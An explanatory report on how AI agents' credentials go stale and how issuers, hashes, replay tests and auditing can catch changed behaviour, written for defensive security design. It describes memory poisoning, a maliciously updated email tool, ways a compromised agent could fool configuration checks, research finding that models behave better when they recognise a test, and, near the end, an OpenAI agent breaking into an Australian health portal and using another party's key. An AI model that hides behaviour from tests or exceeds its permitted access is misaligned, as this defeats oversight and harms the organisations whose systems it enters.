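# Expiry and revocation of AI agents' credentials when their behaviour changes

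## What an agent's credential says, and how it goes out of date

An AI agent is a software system, now usually a language model with a set of tools, that carries out tasks in other systems, such as reading mail, querying databases, booking travel and paying bills. Those systems use a credential to recognise the agent and decide what to let it do. A credential is a signed or secret object, such as a certificate, a token or an API key (in effect a long password for software). Engineers designed most kinds of credential for ordinary programs, which behave the same way until somebody installs a new version. An agent's behaviour can change without any change to its credential when its operator swaps the model, edits its instructions or connects a new tool, or when the agent draws on notes it kept from earlier tasks.

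After an agent's behaviour changes, other systems go on accepting its old credential until it expires or until each of them learns that the issuer has revoked it. Security engineers know this problem well from stolen passwords and compromised websites. Agents add a difficulty because there may be no thief, only an agent presenting its own genuine credential.

### Issuer, holder and verifier

*Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), a World Wide Web Consortium standard, defines a credential as a set of claims that an issuer makes about a subject. A holder keeps the credential and presents it to a verifier, who decides whether to rely on it. For an agent inside a company, the issuer might be the company's login server, and the verifier might be a gateway, a program that stands between the agent and its tools and allows or refuses each call. Engineers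 use the word "credential" more broadly, to include API keys, which contain no claims and give access to anyone who has a copy.

Checking a signed credential is mechanical. The issuer has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes. To sign a credential, the issuer runs the text and the private key through an algorithm that produces a string of characters, the signature. The verifier runs the text, the signature and the public key through a second algorithm, which checks whether the signature is valid. The check fails if anyone has changed even one character of the text or signed it with a different key. The verifier then compares the expiry date with its own clock. If the issuer also publishes the current status of its credentials, or sends out messages about them, the verifier can take that into account.

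A credential's expiry date may have little to do with how long its claim stays true. In a worked example in the standard, a university issues a graduate a signed credential for a degree. The credential expires after 14 days, though the graduate still holds the degree. The opposite can happen with an agent's credential, where a claim can become false weeks before the credential expires.

A valid signature shows that the issuer made the claim and that nobody has altered it since. Sporny and colleagues define verification as establishing that a credential is an authentic and current statement by its issuer, not that the statement is true. Each verifier decides separately, by its own rules, whether to believe that issuer on that subject. A credential with a valid signature and an unexpired date may also have been revoked, meaning that the issuer withdrew it before it expired. Blackburn, Hines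 and colleagues (2026) make this point about payments in *Provable Authority*, where a correctly signed credential may rest on authority that the company has since taken back. Their paper is a preprint by executives of ChainIT, which sells the system it describes, but this point doesn't depend on trusting them, because a signature cannot reflect changes made after signing.

### Who the agent is, what it may do, how it behaves

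Suppose an AI agent pays a company's invoices, making up to 10 calls a minute to the accounting system and the bank through a gateway. It has three credentials. A certificate identifies it as the company's invoice agent. An access token lets it read invoices and start payments for one hour, after which it needs a new token. A behavioural attestation, valid for 90 days, is a signed statement that it passed a safety test. Each credential covers a different claim, and evidence for one claim is not evidence for another.

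The certificate is a claim about identity. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, describe authenticating a person or a company and then linking the agent, or its actions, to that legal identity, much as a licence plate links a car to a driver. This helps a supplier who has been harmed find someone to hold responsible for the damage, but it doesn't show whether the agent will pay the right supplier tomorrow.

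The access token is a claim about what the agent is permitted to do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that reviews 89 sources, distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorization, which determines whether the caller may take a particular action. It also shows that permissions tend to be coarse. A typical one, such as the right to send email, doesn't specify a recipient, purpose or task. The invoice agent's right to start payments is just as coarse, so the agent could send money to a fraudster with a valid token.

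Claims about behaviour are the hardest to make well. Chan and colleagues discuss them under certification, which they treat separately from identity. They suggest that a certificate might cover such things as which tools an agent can reach, how it handles sensitive information, and how much it may do without human review. Some claims about behaviour are fairly easy to check, but no one can yet establish a useful bound on the chance that an agent will ever break a safety rule, and certifying one gives a false sense of security. Certifiers may also fail to check what they certify. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them at all. One researcher found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than those without.

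The three kinds of claim also age differently. Identity hardly ages, because the same company still answers for the agent after the operator swaps the model. A permission holds because the issuer granted it, so it lasts until it expires or the issuer revokes it, however badly the agent behaves in the meantime. The reason for granting it may no longer apply, though. A behavioural attestation reports something the issuer observed but does not control, such as the agent passing a test on a certain date. That report stays true, but the owner of the gateway has to infer from it how the agent will behave today, and that inference becomes less reliable as the result ages.

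Surapani and colleagues list several events that should lead to the revocation of an agent's credential, including changes to the prompt or model, the removal of a tool, and the poisoning of the agent's memory, in which someone plants false or hostile entries in its stored notes. They also describe a less obvious kind of drift. A company approves an agent to read a calendar, and the agent later gains access to email or payments because someone has added a tool to the list it draws on, or because a tool's operator has changed what the tool does. Nobody has deployed new code, and the credential has not changed. An issuer can catch some of these changes by tying the credential to a configuration hash, a short fingerprint of the agent's model, tools and settings. Other changes don't alter the hash, and Chan and colleagues suggest that claims about future behaviour may become outdated simply because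 the agent has been running for a long time.

### Why verifiers work from copies

To catch credentials that have gone out of date, the verifier could ask the issuer about each one at every call. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines the format of the question and the answer for OAuth, the most common framework for giving software limited access to accounts. Many operators avoid this method because it adds traffic and delay. At full speed, the invoice agent makes 14,400 calls a day, so the gateway would send the issuer 14,400 questions and hold up every call until the reply came. With one-hour tokens, the issuer has to act only 24 times a day. Scalekit, a vendor that publishes guidance on authentication for agents, advises against real-time checks where the delay would be unacceptable, and points out that they also make everything depend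 on the issuer's server being up. When that server is down, the gateway has to either fail open, accepting a credential whose status it cannot check, or fail closed, refusing the credential and leaving the invoices unpaid.

Privacy is another reason. In ordinary federated login, where an account with one company gives access to many other services, that company learns which services each person uses. Dublin Core, an organisation that works on metadata standards, gives this as a motive for the World Wide Web Consortium's design, in which the holder carries the credential to the verifier. An issuer that had to answer a query about an agent's credential at every payment would likewise collect a full record of whom the agent's employer pays and when.

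Verifiers check the credential presented to them. The usual access token is a JSON Web Token, a signed piece of text that a gateway can verify with only the issuer's public key, but the issuer may have no way to revoke it. AuthHero, a small open-source login server, does not store its access tokens and so cannot revoke them one by one. An operator who wants to cut someone off ends the underlying session and waits for the tokens to expire. Some verifiers also store their own past decisions. In a Microsoft toolkit for agents, two agents run a short exchange to establish trust, and the software keeps the result for later use. A developer who wants a new check on every call has to request it with a special setting.

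Storing results in this way is reasonable, and the standards allow it. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe how one computer can obtain evidence about the state of another. (They call the party that appraises the evidence the "verifier" and the party that acts on the result the "relying party". Their relying party is what this report calls the verifier.) They note that caching is possible only if some older evidence is tolerated, and that it is most useful when the evidence takes a lot of work to produce. A safety test of an agent certainly takes more work than a signature. But they also warn that a machine's state can change immediately after it has produced its evidence, and that no design removes that possibility. A verifier can only set a freshness limit, the greatest age at which it still accepts a piece of evidence.

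Birkholz and colleagues warn that the facts in a signed statement may be much older than the signature, as when a device records its state at start-up but signs the record only once it has a network connection. The same is true of the invoice agent's credentials. The tester examined the agent on day 0 and signed an attestation. The login server checks that attestation and signs a new access token every hour, and the gateway checks the token before letting a call through. On day 35 the token is less than an hour old, but the test behind it is 35 days old. Each new token repeats the tester's original judgement without renewing it. Blackburn and colleagues therefore set one age limit for the confirmation that a credential has not been revoked and a separate limit for each piece of underlying evidence.

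### The exposure window

The cost of relying on copies can be put as a length of time. The exposure window runs from a harmful change in the agent until no verifier accepts its credential any longer. It can end in two ways, by expiry or by revocation, and whichever comes sooner sets its length:

exposure window = min(R, D + C + P)

Suppose that the invoice agent starts paying the wrong account on day 20 because someone has planted false bank details in its memory.

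| Term | What it measures | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| R | Time from the change until the first expiry at which the issuer refuses renewal | 70 days |
| D | Delay until someone notices the change | 15 days |
| C | Delay until someone decides to revoke | 1 day |
| P | Revocation lag, from the issuer's revocation until the last verifier refuses the credential | 1 hour |

R is 70 days because the attestation lapses on day 90, and the login server issues access tokens only while the attestation is valid and never lets a token outlast it. P is an hour because the gateway checks tokens without contacting the issuer, so a token signed just before the revocation still works for an hour. D + C + P is 16 days and 1 hour, and because this is less than R, it is the exposure. At 10 calls a minute, the agent can make 231,000 calls during that window. If nobody revokes the credential, the window lasts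 the full 70 days, long enough for just over a million calls.

The revocation lag needs its own term because a revocation does not reach everyone at once. Under the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, a request to revoke a token invalidates it and, where applicable, other tokens based on the same grant of access. Lodderstedt, who edited a draft of that standard, writes there that the invalidation is immediate, but that in practice some servers may know of it while others do not. Within one company the delay may be seconds. Between companies it is unknown, and Surapani and colleagues list how quickly partners learn of a revocation among the unresolved questions.

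In the invoice case, though, the lag scarcely matters. Removing it would prevent 600 of the 231,000 calls, while noticing the change five days sooner would prevent 72,000. The lag matters more when someone notices the change quickly. If the gateway's owner sees a strange payment within five minutes and decides within another five, the final hour accounts for most of the 70-minute exposure. An operator who wants to shorten exposure should work out which delay is longest before buying anything.

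The window also depends on when the agent's behaviour changes. If the agent had gone wrong on day 80, R would have been 10 days, and the attestation would have expired before it could be revoked 16 days after the change. The formula also assumes that verifiers discard their stored decisions when the credential behind them expires. A gateway that stores a successful check for a day longer adds up to a day to the window. The formula gives only a length of time, and the damage also depends on what the agent does in that time. An agent that makes one large payment an hour can do more harm than one that makes ten small queries a minute.

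R depends on what happens at renewal, when a new credential is issued to replace one that is about to expire. Between day 20 and day 36 the login server signs 384 new access tokens for an agent that has already gone wrong, because it checks only that the attestation is in date. The one-hour lifetime limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, but the agent itself gets a new one when the old one expires. Only the attestation's expiry can stop the agent, and only if the tester repeats the test before signing again. If renewal is automatic and unchecked, no expiry leads to a refusal and R has no limit. The exposure is then D + C + P, which continues indefinitely if nobody notices the change.

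## Tying a credential to the version of the agent that was tested

If the invoice agent gets a new tool a week after its safety test, its 90-day attestation still has 83 days left, and the gateway cannot use it to detect the change. The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity group, calls this problem "identity drift". Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes this as an agent's capabilities evolving while its levels of trust and authorization stay the same.

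An issuer can limit the drift by describing the tested agent in the credential. The gateway then refuses any agent that no longer fits the description. This works well for changes to an agent's tools, less well for changes to its model, and hardly at all for changes to its memory.

### What can change after the test

The operator may switch the agent to another model, or the provider may update the model without changing its name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI later acknowledged that its tests before release had missed this. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so a credential that recorded only the name would have matched the model before, during and after the update. Some providers let customers ask for a dated version, which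 helps, but the customer still relies on the provider not to change it.

Operators also edit the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each task) and connect new tools. A tool can also change without any action by the operator. In 2025 someone published postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. After several harmless versions, the publisher released one that secretly copied every outgoing email to an outside address. If an operator installed updates automatically, the agent would have started leaking its email even though its model, its prompt and the tool's name had not changed.

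Memory changes most often, because many agents write to it as they work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep notes between tasks, describes attacks in which an instruction planted in one session takes effect in a later one. It also describes a slower effect, in which biases in the stored notes accumulate and change which tools the agent chooses. The false bank details in the invoice agent's memory are a change of this kind.

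Finally, the agent may start handing work to other agents, or a new owner may take it over. Because of differences like these, Chan and colleagues treat each running copy of an agent as a separate instance, with its own history, tools and memory. Two instances of one model can behave differently, so a certificate issued to one may not reliably indicate how the other will behave.

### Which changes should void a credential

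Refusing an agent after every change would be safe, but the agent would hardly ever run. Surapani and colleagues instead reserve revocation for certain cases, including a changed model or prompt, poisoned memory, leaked credentials, abnormal patterns of calls and the end of the task. They ask for a new approval or narrower permissions when an agent gains a tool, a tool's schema (the description of what input it accepts) changes, or the agent delegates to another agent. They also give credentials a "suspended" state between active and retired, so a gateway's owner can stop an agent while someone investigates the change.

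*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes listing the triggers in the attestation itself, in a form that software can read. Each profile has a period of validity and a set of events that end it early. These events include a new area of use, a more consequential kind of action, the loss of a critical control, a new owner, new paths of delegation, and any change to the model or its surrounding software that could alter the tested behaviour. A material change to a shared platform voids the profiles of all the agents running on it.

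The party at risk may want to choose which changes to an agent call for a new evaluation. *Anumati* (2026), a proposal for recording an agent's agreement to a service's policies, includes a hash of the agent's configuration in each record. A financial service can ask for a new evaluation whenever the hash changes, while a low-stakes service can ask for one only when the version number changes.

These lists make more sense when applied to one claim at a time. A new model may invalidate the invoice agent's safety test, but its identity certificate can remain valid. If the agent changes owner, the identity certificate is wrong, but the test result may still hold. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), a design for robots, deliberately keeps an agent's identity hash and certificate valid when an operator upgrades a skill. The hash covers the names of the skills but not their versions, so upgrading "grasp" from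 version 1.0.0 to 1.1.0 leaves it unchanged. This helps track which robot did what. But a safety test tied to the same hash would also remain valid after the upgrade, even though the new grasp might crush something that the old one held gently.

Chan and colleagues raise the problem that claims can go stale simply because an agent has been running for a long time. No list of revocation events can deal with this problem. There is no particular event to trigger a revocation, so only an expiry date will end the claim.

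The EU AI Act uses both methods for high-risk systems. Where an outside body has to assess such a system, its certificate lasts at most five years for AI in regulated products such as lifts, and at most four for uses the Act lists separately, such as biometric identification. The provider can extend the certificate only after a reassessment. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment at any time. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The provider of a system that keeps learning can therefore describe the expected changes in advance and avoid a reassessment for each one. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.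 An agent that pays a company's invoices would probably not count as high-risk, and four years is a long time for an agent whose tools change weekly.

### A certificate bound to the agent's tools

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how to enforce such a rule automatically. The preprint, by an employee of Genupixel Technology, describes software that the author built. It centres on a certificate that contains a hash of the agent's tools. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one.

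The scheme works as follows:

1. The issuer lists the agent's tools, each with an identifier, a version, its permissions and its own hash. For an open-source tool, this is a hash of the source code.
2. Software puts the list into a standard order and format, so that the same tools always produce the same text, and hashes the whole list.
3. The issuer writes that hash into a certificate, along with the provider, name and version of the model, the agent's public key and the dates of validity, and signs it.
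4. When the agent makes a request, the gateway checks the signatures, then hashes the list of tools that the agent has now.
5. If the two hashes differ, the gateway refuses the request. If they match, it goes on to check the agent's permissions and whether the issuer has revoked the certificate.

Suppose the invoice agent has two tools on day 0, one for reading invoices and one for starting payments. On day 12 an engineer adds a web browser so that the agent can look up suppliers' addresses. The tool list now has three entries and a different hash. At 10 calls a minute, the next request reaches the gateway about six seconds later, and the gateway refuses it, even if it is only a request to read an invoice. Without the hash, the gateway would have accepted the attestation for another 78 days. The company can remove the browser or ask the tester to repeat the test with the browser installed.

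For a change like this one, the exposure window almost disappears, because nobody has to notice the change or decide to revoke anything, and no message has to reach the gateway. This holds only at gateways that make the check. A bank that accepts the agent's certificate without checking its tools would not detect the change.

The check takes little computing time. In Zhou's measurements, hashing a list of 10 tools took about 5 millionths of a second, and all the checks and record-keeping together added 0.62 milliseconds to a tool call that normally takes 50 to 500 milliseconds. In a trial with five agents and a live model, the software caught all seven attacks that Zhou staged, including an added tool and a tool with altered code, and raised no false alarms in 630 ordinary calls. Those are good results for a prototype, but Zhou both chose the attacks and built the defence. The paper describes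 nine further attacks as automated tests of the algorithm's correctness, which don't show how well it would resist real attackers.

Zhou states as a formal property that once an agent's tools stop matching its certificate, the gateway refuses the agent from then on. The published algorithm is more lenient, because it compares the current hash with the certificate at each request and keeps no record of earlier mismatches. If the engineer removes the browser an hour later, the hashes match again and the agent regains access, although it may have read a hostile web page in the meantime and saved something from it. The gateway could prevent this by suspending the certificate at the first mismatch until a person lifts the suspension.

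The algorithm also takes the current list of tools as an input. If the agent's own software supplies the list, a compromised agent can submit the old one. A gateway that carries the agent's tool calls gives some protection, because it will detect a call to a tool that isn't in the certificate. But a browser on the agent's own machine can bypass the gateway.

Keeping up with legitimate changes also takes work. Zhou estimates that an agent with 10 tools, each updated weekly, would need about 520 certificate operations a year, and calls this negligible. That is true if the issuer only signs, but if a tester has to retest the agent before each signature, even one test a week covering all the updates comes to 52 safety tests a year. Zhou suggests reducing the number by approving a range of versions, such as any 2.x release of a search tool. This brings back the risk the hash was meant to remove,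 since the harmful release of postmark-mcp came as an ordinary update in a series of harmless ones. A company might reasonably accept a range for a tool that only reads weather data and require an exact hash for one that sends mail or money.

### What the hash leaves out

Zhou's certificate covers what an agent can do but not its working material at the time, such as the conversation and its memory. Changes to memory do not alter the hash, which Zhou presents as a feature. The invoice agent, for example, may write to its memory after every invoice, so a hash that included memory would fail several times an hour. But leaving memory out also means that the false bank details planted on day 20 would pass every check.

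An operator might regularly restore the agent's memory to its state on the day of the test. *Always-On Agents* describes a danger that other researchers identified in work on a system called ACR-Fence. After a restore, an agent tends to repeat its work with slightly different requests, which outside services treat as new. The invoice agent could pay the same supplier twice unless the operator had kept a record of completed payments and the software replayed that record without sending the payments again. A simpler precaution is to keep suppliers' bank details outside the agent's memory, in a database that only named employees can edit.

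Closed-source tools are another weak point because the issuer can't hash code it can't see. Zhou's scheme instead hashes the tool's public description (its name, version, and input and output formats). The company that runs the tool could rewrite it completely without changing the description or its hash. The hash is also of limited use for very general tools. If an agent may run any code it writes, the certificate can record that permission but not what the code will do.

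Zhou's certificate also omits the system prompt. *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) describes a related scheme in which access tokens carry a hash of the agent's prompt, tools and settings, called an agent checksum. Goswami has applied for a patent on the design and submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), first as *Secure Intent Protocol* (2025) and then in revised form as *Agentic JWT Protocol* (2026). The earlier version is marked as an individual submission, which anyone can make, and the IETF had not adopted it.

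Under this scheme, the operator registers the agent with the login server, which computes the checksum itself and stores it. Whenever the agent needs a new access token, a software library on the agent's side recomputes the checksum and sends it with the request. The server compares it with the latest registered value and issues a token only if they match. The token works until it expires, which is after five minutes in an example in the 2025 paper. With the invoice agent's one-hour tokens, a change made just after a token was issued could go unnoticed for an hour, whereas Zhou's gateway would catch a changed tool at the next call.

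By default, *Agentic JWT Protocol* hashes only a tool's name, description and parameters, so developers can improve the tool's code without registering the agent again. An operator can choose a "deep" checksum that also covers the source code, with comments and formatting removed so that only changes to the logic alter the checksum. Only the deep checksum would have had a chance of catching the bad release of postmark-mcp.

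Two other features weaken the checksum as evidence. The library on the agent's side measures the agent, so an attacker who has replaced the library can send the registered value. Goswami has the library send a hash of itself as well, but a false library could copy that too. The draft also lets an operator register a changed agent automatically when installing new software. The server then holds a checksum that matches the new agent, although nobody has tested that agent. For a behavioural attestation, the tester should sign the checksum of the agent it examined, and the gateway should compare the agent's checksum with the signed value and ignore later registrations.

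| Scheme | What the hash or certificate covers | What can change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou | Model name and version, tools, permissions | System prompt, memory, code of closed-source tools |
| *Agentic JWT Protocol* | System prompt, tool descriptions; optionally tool code and model name | Memory; tool code under the default setting |
| *Anumati* | Model name, tools, system prompt, settings for sampling and retrieval | Contents of memory |
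| *ICAN-Deploy* | Names of skills, persona, policy files | New versions of an existing skill |

Hashing more of the configuration catches more changes but also produces more false alarms. According to *Agentic JWT Protocol*, the most common cause of a mismatch is that the two sides clean up the text of the prompt differently before hashing it. For instance, Windows and Unix mark the end of a line with different characters, and that difference alone can lock out an unchanged agent.

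### Checking which model is running

The schemes that record the model identify it by name. An operator who wanted to save money could name an expensive model in the certificate and run a cheap one, and the provider could change the model without changing its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. To find out which model produced an answer, a verifier needs either evidence from the hardware or a way of testing the answers.

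The second method is replay. The tester reruns the declared model on an input the agent has already handled, using the same settings, and compares the two outputs. Zhou's main measure of similarity is the number of positions at which both texts have the same character, divided by the length of the longer text. Identical texts score 1. If the score falls below a chosen threshold, the agent fails on that input.

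A limited number of replays can rule out a large difference between models but not a small one. Suppose that someone has substituted a model whose output differs detectably on a share p of all inputs. The chance that it passes one randomly chosen replay is 1 − p, and the chance that it passes n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does pass all n, the tester can rule out any value of p for which that result would have had a probability below α. What remains is an upper limit on the share of inputs that differ:

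ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

With 100 replays and α = 0.05, the limit is about 3%. Zhou uses a stricter α = 0.01, which raises the limit to 4.5% with 100 replays and 37% with 10. For the invoice agent, a 3% limit would still allow roughly 425 altered answers a day if the model runs once for each of its 14,400 daily calls.

The bound also counts all differences equally, however serious they are. A substituted model that sends money to the wrong account on one invoice in a thousand, and otherwise behaves exactly like the original, would pass 100 random replays about 90% of the time. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand takes around 3,000 replays. The tester also has to choose inputs at random from the agent's real work, because an attacker who can guess the test inputs can make the substituted model match the original on them.

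A more basic difficulty is that a model can give different outputs for the same prompt, even when the operator turns off deliberate randomness. Zhou ran nine models from seven providers repeatedly on the same prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most consistent, with an average similarity of 0.987 between its own runs, and Kimi K2.5 was the least, at 0.169, a 5.8-fold difference. Outputs from different models had an average similarity of 0.114, so two runs of the genuine Kimi were, on average, only slightly more alike than runs of two different models.

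This undermines the bound for most of the models tested. The formula assumes that the agent passes every replay, but a genuine model that fails just 1% of the time through ordinary variation has only a 37% chance of passing 100 replays. A tester can allow a few failures, but that raises the bound on undetected differences. Lowering the threshold lets more genuine outputs pass, but also more substituted ones. Zhou proposes 0.10 for agents that write prose and says that the average for different models lies well below it, but the paper's own figure is 0.114, so the typical output of a substituted model would pass. Even at the best threshold that Zhou found for this measure, 0.146, the share of genuine outputs that fail and the share of substituted outputs that pass add up to 43%. Combining several measures of similarity improves on this, and replay works much better for code, where outputs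 tend to be identical.

In a test closer to a real attack, Zhou retrained three small open models to add hidden harmful behaviours. Ten replays were enough to detect the altered models about 99% of the time, because the retraining had also changed their ordinary answers. Zhou expects that more careful attackers could make the changes harder to detect, and leaves open how well replay would work against them.

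To detect a provider's silent update, the tester should save a set of prompts and outputs on day 0 and compare later outputs with those. If the tester instead reran "the same model" after the update to get the reference outputs, both sets would come from the new version and might match perfectly. For a model that reliably gives the same answer to the same prompt, a few dozen calls could reveal an update within a day. The tester would still have to find out whether the change was harmful.

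### What hardware can show, and for how long

Hardware attestation uses processors with a protected area where code can run out of reach of the machine's owner. When software loads there, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. A verifier can then compare the hash with that of the approved software. This method doesn't depend on how consistently the model writes, and a match is far stronger evidence than a hundred replays. It requires trusting the chip's maker and its supply chain. Zhou notes that most companies offering language models over the internet don't currently provide it, so the customers who most need to know which model they are using usually can't use this check.

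Researchers have also tried to provide the same assurance using only a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular output. Zhou puts the time needed to generate the proof at about 120 seconds per interaction for a 7-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. That delay might be tolerable for a single large bank transfer, but not for an agent making 10 calls a minute.

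Even a perfect hardware report shows only what the machine had loaded when it was measured, and the agent may have changed since then. Programmers call this a time-of-check problem, in which something changes after a program checks it but before the program relies on it. A verifier can make sure that the report is new by sending a random number for the chip to sign along with the hash. But the new signature may still cover an old measurement, as Birkholz and colleagues warned. The measurement also leaves out much of what changes an agent's behaviour. The planted bank details arrive as ordinary data and leave the model's weights unchanged, so a report signed one second ago would still be correct even though the agent's behaviour had changed.

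The changes a verifier catches depend on how often it checks the agent. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulated system for agents that work across several organisations. Just before an agent runs, the system compares the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt with their approved versions. It does this only once, when a request first enters the system, so it would miss a tool replaced halfway through a long task. The simulation also doesn't measure the program files or the underlying machines, which a full hardware attestation would cover.

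Checking at every call leaves a shorter gap between the model reading a tool's description and the call going out. If the tool changes in those few seconds, the call reaches a tool that no longer matches the description the model relied on. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) addresses this by giving each tool its own signed credential, tied to a hash of its description and to the identity of the software behind it. The program that runs the agent saves the credential that came with each description the model read. When the model calls a tool, the program attaches the saved credential and never looks up a newer one, so the gateway can compare the tool the model chose with the one now in place.

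## Noticing a change in behaviour and deciding to revoke

A configuration hash will not reveal the false bank details in the invoice agent's memory. Somebody has to notice the problem from the agent's behaviour, and somebody then has to decide that the evidence justifies revoking its credentials. In the worked example, noticing the problem took 15 days and deciding to revoke took one day, while the revocation took an hour to reach the gateway.

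### How long a rare harmful act stays hidden

The 15-day figure assumes that the agent pays a wrong account once in every 1,000 calls and that an auditor checks 200 random calls a day. As with replays of a model, the chance that n random checks find no harmful calls is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the share of calls that are harmful. With p at one in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks, or 15 days, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful call. By then the agent has made 216,000 calls, about 216 of them harmful.

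The auditor has an even chance of finding a harmful call within 693 checks, or three and a half days. But an auditor who recognises only half of the harmful calls needs 30 days for a 95% chance of finding one. If the agent pays a wrong account only once in 10,000 calls, even an auditor who recognises every harmful call needs 150 days for that 95% chance, and the 90-day attestation will expire before then.

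Checking every call would cut the 15 days to about five hours. No person can read 14,400 calls a day, so the company would need software to do it, probably another language model, which makes mistakes of its own.

It often helps more to check the riskiest kind of call. Suppose that only 288 of the day's calls start payments, and that all the harmful calls are among them. One payment in 20 is then wrong, so an auditor who checks only payments needs 59 checks for the same 95% chance, which is less than a third of a day's work. But the company has to know in advance which calls are risky, and an auditor who checks only payments won't find out that the agent has started leaking suppliers' contracts.

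### Telling a change from bad luck

One wrong payment doesn't show that the agent has changed, because it may have made occasional mistakes when it was safety-tested too. The company needs to know whether mistakes have become more common. A popular method for this is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for inspecting factory output. It keeps a running total of how far each new count of mistakes exceeds a reference value, so a small rise lasting several days adds up to a large number.

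Suppose that the gateway refuses about 40 of the agent's calls on a normal day, with a standard deviation of 8, and that the company wants to detect a rise to 48. It sets the reference value halfway between, at 44, and updates the total every evening:

new total = max(0, old total + today's refusals − 44)

On normal days the total keeps falling back to zero. After a change, the gateway might refuse 47, 51, 43, 52, 49, 50, 46 and 53 calls on successive days. The total would then be 3, 10, 9, 17, 22, 28, 30 and 39. With a threshold of 32, the alarm goes off on the eighth day, although no single day's count looked unusual.

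The choice of threshold is a trade between delay and false alarms. For a total like this one, which tracks only rises, the standard calculation gives these averages, assuming that daily counts are independent and follow a bell curve:

| Threshold | Time between false alarms | Delay after a rise to 48 | Delay after a rise to 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | about 335 days | 8.4 days | 26.6 days |
| 40 | about 930 days | 10.4 days | 38.0 days |

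Raising the threshold from 32 to 40 makes false alarms almost three times rarer, but it delays detection of the larger change by two days and of the smaller change by more than 11 days.

An invoice agent's real traffic will not fit these assumptions well because it rises at the end of the month, so the company should compare each day with similar days. False alarms also increase with the number of agents. A company that runs 100 agents with the higher threshold will still get a false alarm about every nine days.

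The detector works only if it counts something that the change in behaviour affects. If the gateway accepts payments to the false account, the number of refusals may not change, and the company would do better to count payments to accounts that differ from its own records. If software recalculates the average for a "normal" day every week from the latest data, a slow enough drift will be absorbed into the average without setting off an alarm.

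### Why repeating the safety test may not help

Repeating the original safety test every week could miss the change, because testers often work on a fresh copy of an agent. A fresh copy of the invoice agent would have an empty memory, so it would pass every time while the working copy kept paying the wrong account.

Even a test of the working copy can mislead, because models can sometimes tell that they are in a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.92 for people. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats, so tests of agents may be easier for models to recognise.

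Recognising a test is a problem when it changes how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that their models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they believed they were being tested than when they did not. Both studies used models that are now old, and there is little reason to expect newer ones to be worse at spotting a test.

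This undermines the arithmetic above, which assumes that the examined calls are a representative sample of what the agent does. If an agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test, another 3,000 test questions will not reveal the bad behaviour. They may even do harm, because a tester who trusts the result will renew the attestation. Auditing records of the agent's real work avoids the problem if the agent cannot tell which calls auditors will read.

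### How long it took in two real cases

On 18 June 2026 in the United States, early on 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public. The agent ran on an experimental model for internal use and did not have all the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

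OpenAI discovered this only because it began reviewing earlier training and evaluation after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July. The review covered billions of runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened.

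OpenAI took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. On 10 September the company emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff there read the email a day and a half later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the agent got in. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the agency's own systems had not detected the access either, and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would look into why.

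The 29 days did not produce a reliable account. The email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. OpenAI's findings had changed by 28 September, when it published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) relays OpenAI's revised finding that the model had retrieved credentials, among other things. Waiting for certainty before warning those affected can therefore result in a warning that is both late and wrong.

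Revoking a credential would not have ended this access. The agent had found a way to make the portal's server carry out its instructions without an account or password, so Services Australia had no login to cancel. In a related incident, OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a health reporting system in Victoria. The key belonged to somebody else, so cancelling every credential OpenAI had given its agents would not have disabled it.

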